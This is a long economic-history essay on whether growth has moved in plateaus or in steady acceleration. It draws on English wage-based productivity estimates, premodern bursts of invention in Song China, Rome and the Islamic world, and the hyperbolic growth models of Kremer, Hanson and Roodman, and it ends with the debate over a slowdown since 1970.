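The argument depends on wages following what workers produced. James Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, calls that a very strong assumption for a country of open fields, commons and customary tenancies. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, the results would not change. If the underpayment gradually shrank, their estimates would overstate growth, and they would miss progress before 1600 only if it grew.

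Changes in the number of days people worked could also distort the comparison between 1300 and 1630. One reconstruction shows days worked falling sharply after the Black Death, returning to their old level by the early 1600s and then climbing well above it. Days worked were about the same in both years, so the comparison still holds. Adjusting for days worked raises estimated later growth to 3% and then 6% a decade but doesn't change when growth began.

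New technology can appear even when this measure shows zero growth. Printing reached England between those two dates, and the price of books fell enormously. But by Clark's estimate, labourers spent three-quarters of their budget on food and drink, so cheaper books would hardly have affected their real wages. The estimates are a better guide to how well England fed, clothed and housed people than to the full range of what it could make.

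### Other estimates for England

In 2006 Clark also concluded that English technology was static between 1240 and 1600. Clark's later productivity series is much stranger, because it shows productivity no higher in the mid-1800s than in the 1400s. Clark calculated it from wages, rents and returns on capital, and remarked that its swings before industrialisation would be inexplicable if real. Bouscasse and colleagues found that productivity rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. The economic historian Robert Allen, who studied only farming, and only at a few dates, found a rise of 162%. Clark's later series therefore seems the least believable of the three.

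Estimates of total output pose a more serious challenge. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015) found that income per head doubled between 1270 and 1700. An earlier version, *English Economic Growth*, put growth at 0.20% a year, with the fastest growth during the Black Death crisis and in the second half of the 1600s.

Much of this is compatible with zero productivity growth before 1600. Plague survivors had more land and equipment each, so income per head could rise without better technology, and Bouscasse and colleagues also find growth in the later 1600s. But *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) accounts for land, labour and capital and still finds strong productivity growth after the Black Death, which conflicts with Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates. Broadberry and Zhai's method requires a reconstruction of the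 whole economy's output, while Bouscasse and colleagues' method needs only wages and population but relies on the assumption that wages tracked output. Neither method is clearly more reliable for the 1300s.

Estimates of when sustained growth began lie closer together. Bouscasse and colleagues favour 1600, Clark the 1630s or 1640s (according to Robinson), and Broadberry and Zhai the mid-1600s. All these dates come before steam power transformed industry. Job titles offer some further support. *Smithian growth in Britain before the Industrial Revolution, 1500-1800* uses them to measure the division of labour, which was over two and a half times as advanced by 1800 as in the early 1500s.

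### How much growth could "zero" hide?

The margin of error around an estimate of zero productivity growth can include very slow growth. World population grew by about 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, according to the data in Kremer's 1993 study. In a Malthusian economy with an *α* of 0.70, that corresponds to productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which Bouscasse and colleagues note is well within their range for England before 1600.

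Growth of 0.4% a decade would add up to about 15% over 350 years. In their simple model, chance gains and setbacks change productivity by around 3% in a typical decade. These changes could easily add up to 15% or more, so slightly bad luck could have cancelled a slow upward trend. DeLong's rate for 800 to 1500, about 0.6% a decade, also lies within the range. The English evidence rules out modern growth before 1600, but it can't distinguish a complete standstill from the very slow progress that world population suggests.

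### How strong was the pull back to low wages?

England's population responded only weakly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, wages and population took between 115 and 356 years to get halfway back to normal, depending on how the model treats days worked. In the version with constant working days, the data are consistent with no response at all. Persson had pointed out that many earlier studies also failed to find the strong pull towards subsistence that Malthus described.

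When the Malthusian pull on wages is weak, productivity growth can raise them substantially. In the version with changing working days, steady productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double the wage compared with no growth, and 6% would quadruple it. With these estimates, the Malthusian model allows for centuries of prosperity like that of ancient Greece, Rome and Song China. Jack Goldstone calls such periods efflorescences, and historians have used them as evidence against the model.

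### The rest of the world

England and the Netherlands were unusual. Broadberry and Zhai report that incomes in Italy and Spain rose and fell between 1300 and 1800 without a lasting trend, and estimates for France, Sweden, Poland, Portugal and Germany look similar, though Germany may have begun a slow transition in the second half of the 1600s, according to *Economic Growth in Germany, 1500–1850*. In *Dating the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) stresses the difference between economies that shrank after growing and those that held their gains. Britain belonged to the second group, so each burst of growth started from a higher base.

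*Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) estimates that China's income per head rose from 380 dollars in 220 BC to 1,430 in AD 1000, then fell to about 550 by the early 1900s (all in 1990 international dollars). Early figures like these are rough, but they suggest that incomes rose nearly fourfold before a long decline, rather than staying at subsistence throughout.

### Which kind of stagnation?

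Most people's living standards can fairly be called stagnant over the long run. Wages and incomes varied several-fold between places and centuries, but there is little sign of a lasting rise before 1800 outside north-western Europe. Technology was stagnant only by modern standards. The population grew a hundredfold while living standards stayed roughly the same, which would have been impossible without better ways of using land.

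The farming era as a whole was not a plateau either, because progress was faster than before. DeLong's index grew by about 0.002% a year in the 40,000 years before farming and by roughly ten times that between 8000 BC and 1500. The best candidate for a worldwide plateau within the era is AD 150 to 800, when growth in the index fell by almost nine-tenths. Clark's figures show a similar drop in the first millennium. Both depend heavily on population estimates, though, and disease or war can reduce a population without any loss of technology. If incomes rose as the population fell, an index that assumes flat incomes would wrongly show a technological decline.

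People at the time would have had trouble noticing any progress. At DeLong's rate for 800 to 1500, technology improved by a little over 3% in a 60-year lifetime. The same improvement takes less than two years at the rate since 1870.

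## Why did inventive periods before 1800 come to an end?

Progress in the farming era was slow on average, but there were some fast bursts. Goldstone (2002) argued in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* that many premodern economies had efflorescences, in which population, living standards, towns and technology grew together. In a passage DeLong quotes in *Malthusian History Not Static*, Goldstone defines an efflorescence as the opposite of a crisis, a fairly sharp and often unexpected upturn, usually accompanied by political expansion and new institutions, which later generations may remember as a golden age. The growth comes partly from wider trade and partly from invention, so either can fade first.

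The inventive periods before 1800 are the closest historical cases of a plateau after fast progress. Song China, the Roman world and the Islamic world under the Abbasid caliphs all left records that historians can count, though these measure different things.

### Song China

Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China printed books in large numbers, built spinning machines and watermills, and smelted iron with coke. Morris (2010) collects the evidence on metals in *Social Development*. The historian Robert Hartwell used tax records to estimate that China made 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron in 1078, about 12 times its output in 850 and more than half of what Europe made in 1700. Peter Golas thought the estimate was ten times too high. Donald Wagner later concluded that Hartwell had misread some texts but that his estimate was roughly right, and Qi Xia calculated separately that farm tools alone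 needed 70,000 tons a year. Pollution from Chinese metalworking also left traces in polar ice.

The boom in metals is therefore fairly certain, but an estimate for one year can't show when output began to fall. Jurchen invaders from the north-east took the capital, Kaifeng, in 1127, and the Mongols had conquered the south by 1279. Morris describes the 1200s and 1300s as a time of massive population loss, ruined cities and collapsing trade.

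### The Roman world

The Romans were better at building on a large scale than at inventing. They used concrete, aqueducts, watermills and blown glass across an empire of tens of millions of people. The best-dated record of their economy is the lead in Greenland's ice, which drifted there from European smelters, mostly from silver production. The University of Oxford's *Lead pollution in Greenland ice shows rise and fall of ancient European civilizations* describes more than 21,000 measurements covering 1100 BC to AD 800. Lead emissions in the first two centuries of the empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in AD 165, and did not recover for more than 500 years.

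The date of the fall in lead pollution is much more certain than its meaning. The silver content of coins fell at the same time, according to *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (2018), so lead pollution tracks silver mining at least as much as the wider economy. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* found that lead records also differ a lot between regions. Known Mediterranean shipwrecks peak in number around the first centuries BC and AD and then drop, but the drop may partly reflect a later shift from pottery jars to barrels. Divers usually spot a wreck by its pile of jars, and barrels rot.

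### The Islamic world

After the Abbasid revolution of 750, officials in Baghdad paid for translations of Greek science, and scholars then developed algebra, trigonometry and optics. In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, Chaney (2023) measured what followed using data on 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500, perhaps 40% of all who wrote in the Islamic world.

| Century of death | Authors | Share who were scientists | Number of scientists | Share with a madrasa post |
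|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 2,861 | 3.5% | 100 | 0% |
| 900s | 5,282 | 4.0% | 211 | 0.2% |
| 1000s | 6,540 | 3.0% | 194 | 0.3% |
| 1100s | 5,242 | 2.7% | 142 | 1.6% |
| 1200s | 5,437 | 3.0% | 161 | 2.9% |
| 1300s | 3,727 | 2.0% | 75 | 7.8% |
| 1400s | 2,799 | 1.4% | 40 | 7.2% |

*The number of scientists is the share multiplied by the number of authors. A madrasa was a college of Islamic law.*

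George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes deny that science declined in this period, and some fine late work supports their view. Ibn al-Shatir, for example, built planetary models in Damascus in the 1300s that closely resemble those of Copernicus. Historians rediscovered them only in the 1950s, so modern libraries may have neglected late authors. Chaney answers that the decline also appears in biographical dictionaries compiled in the Islamic world, some of them before the decline began. That seems a good reply, although a count of authors doesn't measure the quality of their science or the state of practical technology.

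### Morris's index

Morris's index of social development, meaning a society's ability to get things done, adds scores for energy used per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology. The leading society in 2000 sets the maximum of 250 points for each score. Morris's "West" covers societies descended from the first farmers of the Middle East, so it includes Baghdad as well as Rome, and the scores are for whichever of its regions was most developed at the time.

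| Year | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| AD 100 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| 500 | 34.8 | 30.3 |
| 700 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| 1000 | 30.3 | 41.6 |
| 1200 | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| 1400 | 29.7 | 36.5 |
| 1700 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 2000 | 906 | 565 |

*Morris prints 45.3 for the East in 1700, but the four parts add up to 42.3.*

Morris gives Rome and Song China almost the same peak score and suggests that both had reached the limits of an economy without fossil fuels. But the match is weak evidence of a ceiling because the two scores are not independent. Morris had no direct measure of energy use under the Song. He placed it near the Roman level partly because of evidence from iron production and pollution in polar ice, and partly because China had no industrial revolution.

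Morris accepts that the scores rest on judgement and are bound to be wrong, but thinks they are probably off by less than 10%. Larger errors would imply, for instance, that imperial Rome was almost as developed as Japan in 1900. Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, objects more to what the index measures. Energy makes up 75% to 90% of most scores before industrialisation, and Pomeranz would call the result "power" rather than development. The size of the largest city is also a poor guide to urban life as a whole. This matters for the declines in the table, because shrinking cities account for more than half of the Western fall between AD 100 and 700 and about three-quarters of the Eastern fall between 1200 and 1400. The index also barely reflects invention, as the West gained less than two points between 700 and 1000, the greatest age of Islamic science.

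### Cheap labour

Mark Elvin argued that China was caught in a high-level equilibrium trap, in which its huge population made labour too cheap for most machines to be profitable. If a machine costs 100 coins a year and saves 150 days of work, its owner gains 50 coins a year when the daily wage is one coin, but loses 25 when it is half a coin. He also argued that farming and transport had become as efficient as muscle, wood and water allowed, so the first crude attempts at better methods would have reduced output.

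The standard example is a water-powered machine for spinning hemp, which Chinese manuals described in the early 1300s. Farmers then turned to cotton, which yields more fibre per field. Cotton fibres are too short for the machine, nobody adapted it, and by the 1600s people had forgotten it.

The trap does not explain the timing well. Wars and epidemics killed so many people in the 1200s and 1300s that labour should have become more expensive just as the burst of invention ended. Elvin's labour surplus came later, so it can better explain why no second burst followed. Even that explanation is disputed, because historians have since found plenty of economic change between 1644 and 1911, and Morris estimates that energy use per person rose by almost a fifth between 1200 and 1800. Other scholars, however, estimate that Chinese income fell over the same centuries.

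The cheap-labour explanation fits Rome poorly as well. By one estimate, Roman wages in 301 bought about as much as Beijing wages in 1738, yet the Romans built watermills. The Antonine plague should have made workers scarce, but no wave of new machines followed it. Cheap labour also can't discourage inventions that save something other than labour. Song ironmasters, for example, adopted coke because wood was running out. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, makes a similar point about Britain, where the first steam pumps replaced horses.

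### Invasion and disease

Rome is the strongest case for an outside shock, since lead emissions fell just as the plague arrived. The later stages are harder to explain. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* attributes the low emissions after 500 to another plague, a colder climate and the collapse of Roman institutions in the west, and notes that scholars still dispute how much each mattered. In China the invasions clearly did great damage, though Morris places the Eastern peak in 1200, more than 70 years after the north fell.

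Chaney doubts that the Mongols or the Crusades were central to the decline of Islamic science, because the regional pattern of the decline does not match the invasions. East of Alexandria, the share of scientists dropped from 5.0% before 1000 to 3.5% in the 1000s, long before the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258. It then held roughly steady for two centuries before falling to 2.5% in the 1300s and about 2% in the 1400s. The first drop must have had another cause, but the Mongols and the Black Death could explain much of the second. The Mongol invasion also did not end research immediately. In 1259 the Mongol ruler Hulagu founded an observatory at Maragha, in Iran, which became one of the best in the world.

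A shock can explain why output fell but not why invention failed to resume. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, yet Europe had the printing press a century later.

### Vested interests and changing ideas

New techniques and ideas threaten people who benefit from the old ones. Chaney explains the decline of Islamic science this way. Secular officials had supported mathematics because it helped them run the state, and rational argument because it weakened conservative religious leaders. From the eleventh century those leaders gained salaried posts and control of the colleges, and ambitious young men studied law instead, so the number of scientists could fall without a ban on science.

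The evidence only partly fits this account. Madrasa posts were still rare in the 1000s, when the first drop came, though Chaney suggests that the posts lagged behind the change in political power. In North Africa and Islamic Spain, the share of authors who wrote on science fell to about 0.5% in the 1400s. Hardly any authors there had madrasa posts even then, though religious titles did become more common.

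Evidence for blocking elsewhere is weaker. Suetonius tells of an engineer who offered the Roman emperor Vespasian a cheap way to move heavy columns. Vespasian rewarded him but declined the offer because he wanted to keep the poor in work. This is a single anecdote, and Roman builders freely used cranes and mills. In China, the Ming government ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s and restricted private sea trade, but this was long after the Song dynasty. Rulers could also block a technique only within their own territory, and any national limit on AI would face the same difficulty.

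Some historians put more weight on what scholars wanted to study. Elvin thought that Chinese thinkers turned from nature to moral and social philosophy around the 1300s. Among works from the Islamic world listed in a seventeenth-century bibliography, the share that were commentaries on earlier books rose from under 10% before 1000 to over 30% in the 1400s. But commentaries could contain discoveries. Ibn al-Nafis used one on Avicenna's anatomy to describe how blood passes through the lungs. A change in scholars' interests is also hard to distinguish from a change in who paid them. Rome does not support this explanation, since lead emissions collapsed more than a century before the empire adopted Christianity.

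### Scholars and craftsmen

Joel Mokyr has argued that techniques stop improving when nobody knows why they work. A craftsman can find a better method by trial and error, but soon runs out of promising things to try. Someone who understands the principle can see what else might work. Progress therefore depends on contact between people who study nature and people who make things.

The steam engine is the usual example. In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that steam could spin, but nobody is known to have made it do useful work. Goldstone stresses that British engineers of the 1700s could draw on knowledge of vacuums and air pressure, which had reached ordinary mechanics. In *Economic Revolution*, Edwards (2013) similarly treats Song China as the start of a premodern economic revolution, which grew slowly because it did not rest on science.

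Links between scholars and craftsmen did exist, however. In the 1090s the Song official Su Song had a water-driven astronomical clock built that was about 12 metres high, and Islamic astronomers worked closely with instrument makers. The difference from Britain was one of degree, and nobody has measured it. Goldstone criticises other historians for reasoning backwards from the known outcome, but a list of necessary conditions drawn only from Britain has the same weakness. Mokyr's explanation is still the most useful for why none of the three bursts sustained itself, but it does little to explain when each one ended.

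### How a burst can fade without a disaster

Steinsson notes that efflorescences could last a few hundred years before living standards fell back. The slow response of population in England suggests how. Suppose that a burst of invention raises incomes by 40% and then stops, and that the gain halves every 115 or 356 years, the two ends of the range estimated for England:

| Years after invention stops | Gain left if half fades in 115 years | Gain left if half fades in 356 years |
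|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 100 | 22% | 33% |
| 200 | 12% | 27% |
| 400 | 4% | 18% |

In the model, people would stay prosperous for several generations after progress ended, but their descendants would be poor again even though no knowledge had been lost. We can tell this kind of fade from a collapse by looking at population, which keeps growing as incomes fall in a fade but declines along with output in a collapse. China looks like a fade over the long run, since its population grew from about 120 million in 1200 to over 300 million in 1800. The western Roman empire looks like a collapse. England's slow response may not apply to either case, and the model doesn't explain why invention stopped.

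Not every inventive period had to fade. Broadberry counts Holland, like Britain, among the economies that held their gains. Others think Dutch income per head peaked in the 1590s and then stagnated for two centuries, which would make Holland's experience a literal plateau.

### Did people lose knowledge or stop adding to it?

Some techniques disappeared. The Jurchen carried off Su Song's clock in 1127, and the Song court never managed to build another. Western Europe largely stopped building in concrete. These were specialised skills that depended on rich patrons, while everyday techniques survived and often spread. Watermills became more common in Europe after Rome fell, and a Chinese farming manual from the 530s is more detailed than anything from the Han empire, which had collapsed three centuries earlier.

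Chinese farming after the Song dynasty is a clearer case of knowledge that stopped growing. Dwight Perkins calculated that the Yangzi delta produced 3.5 tonnes of rice per hectare by 1300, twice what English fields yielded in 1800. The best Chinese farmers of the 1800s did no better than those of the 1300s, but average productivity could still rise for centuries because many more farmers adopted the best methods.

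### Do rival centres prevent a worldwide halt?

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no society had stayed highly inventive for long. Mokyr blames vested interests for this, and adds that progress can continue if other societies take over when one stalls. The three bursts partly support this. Islamic scholars built on Greek science, Europeans translated the Islamic scholars' work into Latin, and paper spread from China to both. On Morris's index, the West's score fell to 28, but the East's rose as the West's fell, so the higher of the two never dropped much below 33.

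Rival centres prevented a worldwide collapse on this measure, but the leading score took some 1,600 years to pass Rome's 43.3, which it did only in the 1700s. The index gives very little weight to invention, so this standstill was in power and city size more than in technology. Printing, gunpowder and the compass all date from those centuries.

Rivalry alone does not guarantee progress. Goldstone points out that the states of South and South-East Asia fought one another for centuries without industrialising, and that war destroys capital. Rival centres also offer little protection against a shock that reaches all of them. Both of Morris's scores fell between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death spread across Eurasia along the routes that carried goods and inventions.

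## Does the long record of growth show steady acceleration or separate steps?

Bursts of invention faded before 1800, but world population kept growing over the long run, and its growth sped up. The table uses estimates that Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, took from earlier scholars.

| Period | People at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
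| 1,000,000–300,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million | 0.04% | 1,800 years |
| AD 1–1500 | 170 million | 0.06% | 1,100 years |
| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800–1900 | 900 million | 0.6% | 120 years |
| 1900–1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |

Some researchers see the long record of growth as one continuous acceleration, with farming and industry as parts of a single process. Others see a few long eras, each with its own steady growth rate, separated by fairly quick transitions. A less common view is that growth slowed late in each era until another breakthrough restarted it. This is the only one of the three views in which plateaus are a normal part of history.

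### More people, more ideas

Kremer explained the acceleration by adding an assumption about ideas to the Malthusian model:

1. Better technology supports more people. If land's exponent *α* is one third, a 1% improvement supports about 3% more.
2. More people have more ideas. Kremer assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore improves at a rate of *g* × *L*, where *L* is the population and *g* is a constant.
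3. Population growth is therefore (*g*/*α*) × *L*. Twice as many people grow twice as fast.

Suppose that a population of 100 million starts out growing by 0.05% a year, and that its growth rate rises in proportion to its size. The population doubles in 1,000 years, then in another 500, then in another 250. All later doublings also fit within 2,000 years of the start, which is why a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

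The model applies to people who can share ideas, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should be richer than small ones. Belgium, for example, can use technology invented anywhere. For the world as a whole, Kremer compared population with subsequent population growth over 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. Kremer chose a rate of invention that matched the Old World's actual population density in 1500, then calculated the densities that the same rate implied for the other regions.

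| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Density implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' technology also ranked in order of land area. If population had no effect on invention, the chance of this ordering would be 1 in 24. Including tiny Flinders Island, whose people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them, lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

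These odds overstate the evidence, because the regions differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the wild plants and animals that people could easily domesticate, which would put it first regardless of its size. The model underestimates the population of the Americas by a factor of six. It also needs a rate of invention about six times the one that fits world population. The comparison supports a link between population and invention, but it provides little evidence about whether growth accelerated smoothly.

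### A series of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998, revised 2000), describes history as a few eras of exponential growth. Hanson fitted two models to DeLong's estimates of world product, using different population figures for the earliest dates. One model is a sum of four exponentials. The other has three and lets each transition be gradual or sudden.

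| | Four exponentials | Three exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting: doubling time | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming: doubling time | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate mode, dominant from 1730 | 58 years | none |
| Industry: doubling time | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |

A new mode can exist for a long time before it noticeably affects total growth. If an industrial sector makes up 1% of a farming economy and doubles every 15 years, it hardly changes total growth at first but reaches half the economy in about a century. Farming would take some 6,000 years to grow from 1% to half of a hunting economy. An apparently sudden jump in the growth rate can therefore come from a sector that had long been growing steadily.

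Growth in the farming mode would have been as hard to notice as the era's technical progress. With a doubling time of 909 years, output grows by about 2% in a 25-year generation. But in Hanson's second version, farming became the dominant mode in 4856 BC, and from then until 1700 output doubles about seven times, which is roughly 150-fold growth. Kremer's population figures rise by a similar factor, from 5 million in 5000 BC to 610 million in 1700.

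Hanson's best hyperbola had an average error of 10%, far worse than either exponential version, and reached infinity in 2004. But the comparison gives the exponentials an advantage, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three. An error below 2% is also less impressive when much of the early series is guesswork.

Later growth provides a better test. Fitted only to data up to 1900, the version with four exponentials gave 35-fold growth in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version with three, which Hanson prefers, gave 22-fold. When fitted to data up to 2000, the three-exponential version implies that world product would be doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but the latest doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

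### Steady acceleration with random shocks

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful statistical model of continuous acceleration. He estimated how the growth rate of world product since 10,000 BC depended on the size of world product in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). Apart from a small constant and random shocks, the growth rate was proportional to output raised to the power of 0.55 (standard error 0.05).

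An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model has an exponent of one. With an exponent of 0.55, the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Growth accelerates more slowly than in Kremer's model, but output still reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from output in 2019, the median date for this is 2047.

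The shocks matter because their effects persist. A plague that delays one invention also delays everything that follows from it. Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows 20 simulated histories that start from the same point. In one, world product reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual world product stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of such simulations, so the model fits the general shape of the record well.

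The Industrial Revolution fits the model less well. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. One such result could be chance, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile in the same exercise, even with the earlier surge included in the data. Output was unusually low at all four data points since 1990. Roodman concluded that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, which is evidence for at least one step.

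### How good are the early figures?

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the early figures are too poor to support a hyperbolic trend. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-off change in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

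Some of the figures also depend on assumptions about how growth works. Roodman assumed an income of 400 dollars per person for 10,000 BC and earlier, and filled gaps between later estimates before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, world income per head in the data falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although wages in Europe rose after the Black Death. Kremer considered whether the population estimates were biased in favour of acceleration, and thought any bias probably ran the other way, because Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the estimates, seemed to picture population levelling off between major inventions.

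A modest error in one population estimate can change whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, noted in a comment replying to Garfinkel that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the estimate for AD 1 would be enough. The table shows the effect of raising Kremer's figure of 170 million by that factor.

| | 170 million people in AD 1 | 255 million people in AD 1 |
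|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 1,850 years | 1,670 years |
| Doubling time, AD 1–1500 | 1,130 years | 2,030 years |

With the higher figure, growth slows instead of speeding up. One database that Roodman used gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for AD 1, so such an error is quite possible.

Christiano accepted that these data are weak evidence, but denied that this favours separate steps. Without them, he argued, we have to rely more on which explanation is simpler, and continuous acceleration needs fewer adjustable numbers. The evidence is better after 1500, when growth sped up over several centuries in a way that three simple exponentials fit badly. He added that the idea of distinct revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects.

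Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. Foraging, farming and industrial societies also differ so much in energy, transport and education that different growth rates would not be surprising. In Garfinkel's regression on population data up to 1700, the exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes ordinary exponential growth.

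Roodman replied that what matters is whether the exponent is above zero, not whether it equals one as in Kremer's model, because any positive exponent leads to infinity. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but pointed out that this doesn't make another acceleration less likely.

Christiano seems right that bad data isn't evidence for steps, but simplicity is a weak reason to prefer a smooth curve across such different societies. Growth has clearly been much faster since 1500 than before, though the figures can't show whether it was already accelerating between the start of farming and 1500.

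### Did each era slow down before the next?

Kremer attributed to McEvedy and Jones the view that population rises after a great invention such as farming, then levels off until the next one. This pattern would be a series of S-curves, and some of Kremer's figures fit it. Population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but not at all between AD 200 and 400. Growth then recovered to 0.19% a year in the eleventh century, long before the Industrial Revolution. The farming era therefore can't have been a single S-curve, though it could have contained several.

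Archaeologists also estimate past populations from the number of radiocarbon dates for each period, since more people leave more remains to date. Several of the regional series Garfinkel examined show isolated periods of rapid growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming. Christiano doubts that the method works when people are changing how they live, because a settled village may leave more datable material than the same number of foragers.

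Theodore Modis applies a single S-curve to the whole of human history. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the control of fire and proceeds as follows:

1. Modis gathered 128 milestones, mostly from lists by Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT.
2. He grouped them into 14 major ones, the last of which is the emergence of AI in 2023.
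3. He assumed that all 14 were equally important, and scored the complexity each one added as 1 divided by the number of years until the next. If the next milestone came 28 years later, the score is 1/28.
4. He fitted the scores to the slope of a logistic curve, using the milestones' order instead of their dates.

The curve peaks at about the present. The next three milestones would come around 2050–2052, 2085–2092 and 2142–2163, so major changes would become steadily rarer.

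The forecast depends heavily on the choice of milestones. Because all of them count as equally important, the scores measure only how closely they are spaced, and this spacing can be skewed because people remember recent events better than distant ones. Modis acknowledges this problem but thinks that the greatest events survive in memory. More seriously, all 13 scores come from before the peak. AI has no score yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come. The predicted decline therefore comes from the choice of a logistic curve, not from an observed slowdown. An earlier forecast by Modis placed the milestone that turned out to be AI around 2033, ten years too late.

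### The end of the hyperbolic trend

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. The curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population did not fall clearly below it until around 1993.

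The population growth rate peaked much earlier. Roodman dates the peak to 1968, at 2.1% a year, and the rate had halved by 2019. If Kremer's relationship still held, today's population of more than 8 billion would be growing by over 4% a year. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) cites a UN projection that population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and then decline.

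Kremer's fuller model allows for such a break. Population growth has a maximum rate, so incomes begin to rise once technology improves quickly enough. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth falls without any food shortage.

World product also left the hyperbolic path, but less abruptly because poorer countries were catching up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that output fell well behind the trend during the twentieth century and that its acceleration had reversed over the last 50 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. As long as extra output led to more people, it also led to more inventors, whose ideas raised output further. That loop broke once rising incomes no longer led families to have more children.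 If new ideas also become harder to find, even steady growth requires a rising number of researchers.

Rising output no longer leads to more births, which is a good reason not to extend Roodman's curve to 2047. Growth could still accelerate again if something other than births, such as AI, increases the supply of researchers.

### What would follow another jump?

If growth naturally accelerates, a new jump would lead to a plateau only when it met a limit or the feedback loop broke again. If the loop broke, growth might continue at a steady rate, as it did in the twentieth century, but a physical limit could be much worse. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, the simulated take-off ended in a collapse.

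If growth comes in separate exponential modes, it would settle at a much faster rate after the next transition. Hanson compared past transitions and estimated that the next mode might double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The estimate is extremely speculative because it rests on three earlier changes of pace, one of them a comparison with the growth of animal brains. If output doubled every two weeks, it would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, so the mode could not last long. Even if output doubled every two years, 20 doublings would take only 40 years, and Hanson expected growth to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

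The two main readings therefore have similar implications, as Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out. Both make a dramatic acceleration this century plausible, with limits not long afterwards. Those limits would cause the plateau, and the historical record doesn't show how high they are.

If each era is an S-curve, growth could level off well below any physical limit because people had used up what one breakthrough made possible. The plateau would last until the next breakthrough. Past eras are a poor guide to how long a plateau would last, since there are few of them and it isn't clear that they levelled off.

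## Has progress slowed since about 1970?

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that the United States had used up its easy sources of growth, such as free land and the great inventions of the late 1800s. Gordon (2016) makes a similar case with more data in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. US output per hour of work grew by 1.50% a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970 and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Increases in education and capital per worker contributed about the same amount in each period. The difference came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that education and capital don't explain, which grew almost three times as fast in the middle period as in the other two.

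Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that some inventions matter far more than others. Electricity and the internal combustion engine arrived close together and transformed homes, work and travel. Since 1970, progress has been rapid in entertainment, communication and computing, but slower in food, clothing, housing, transport and health.

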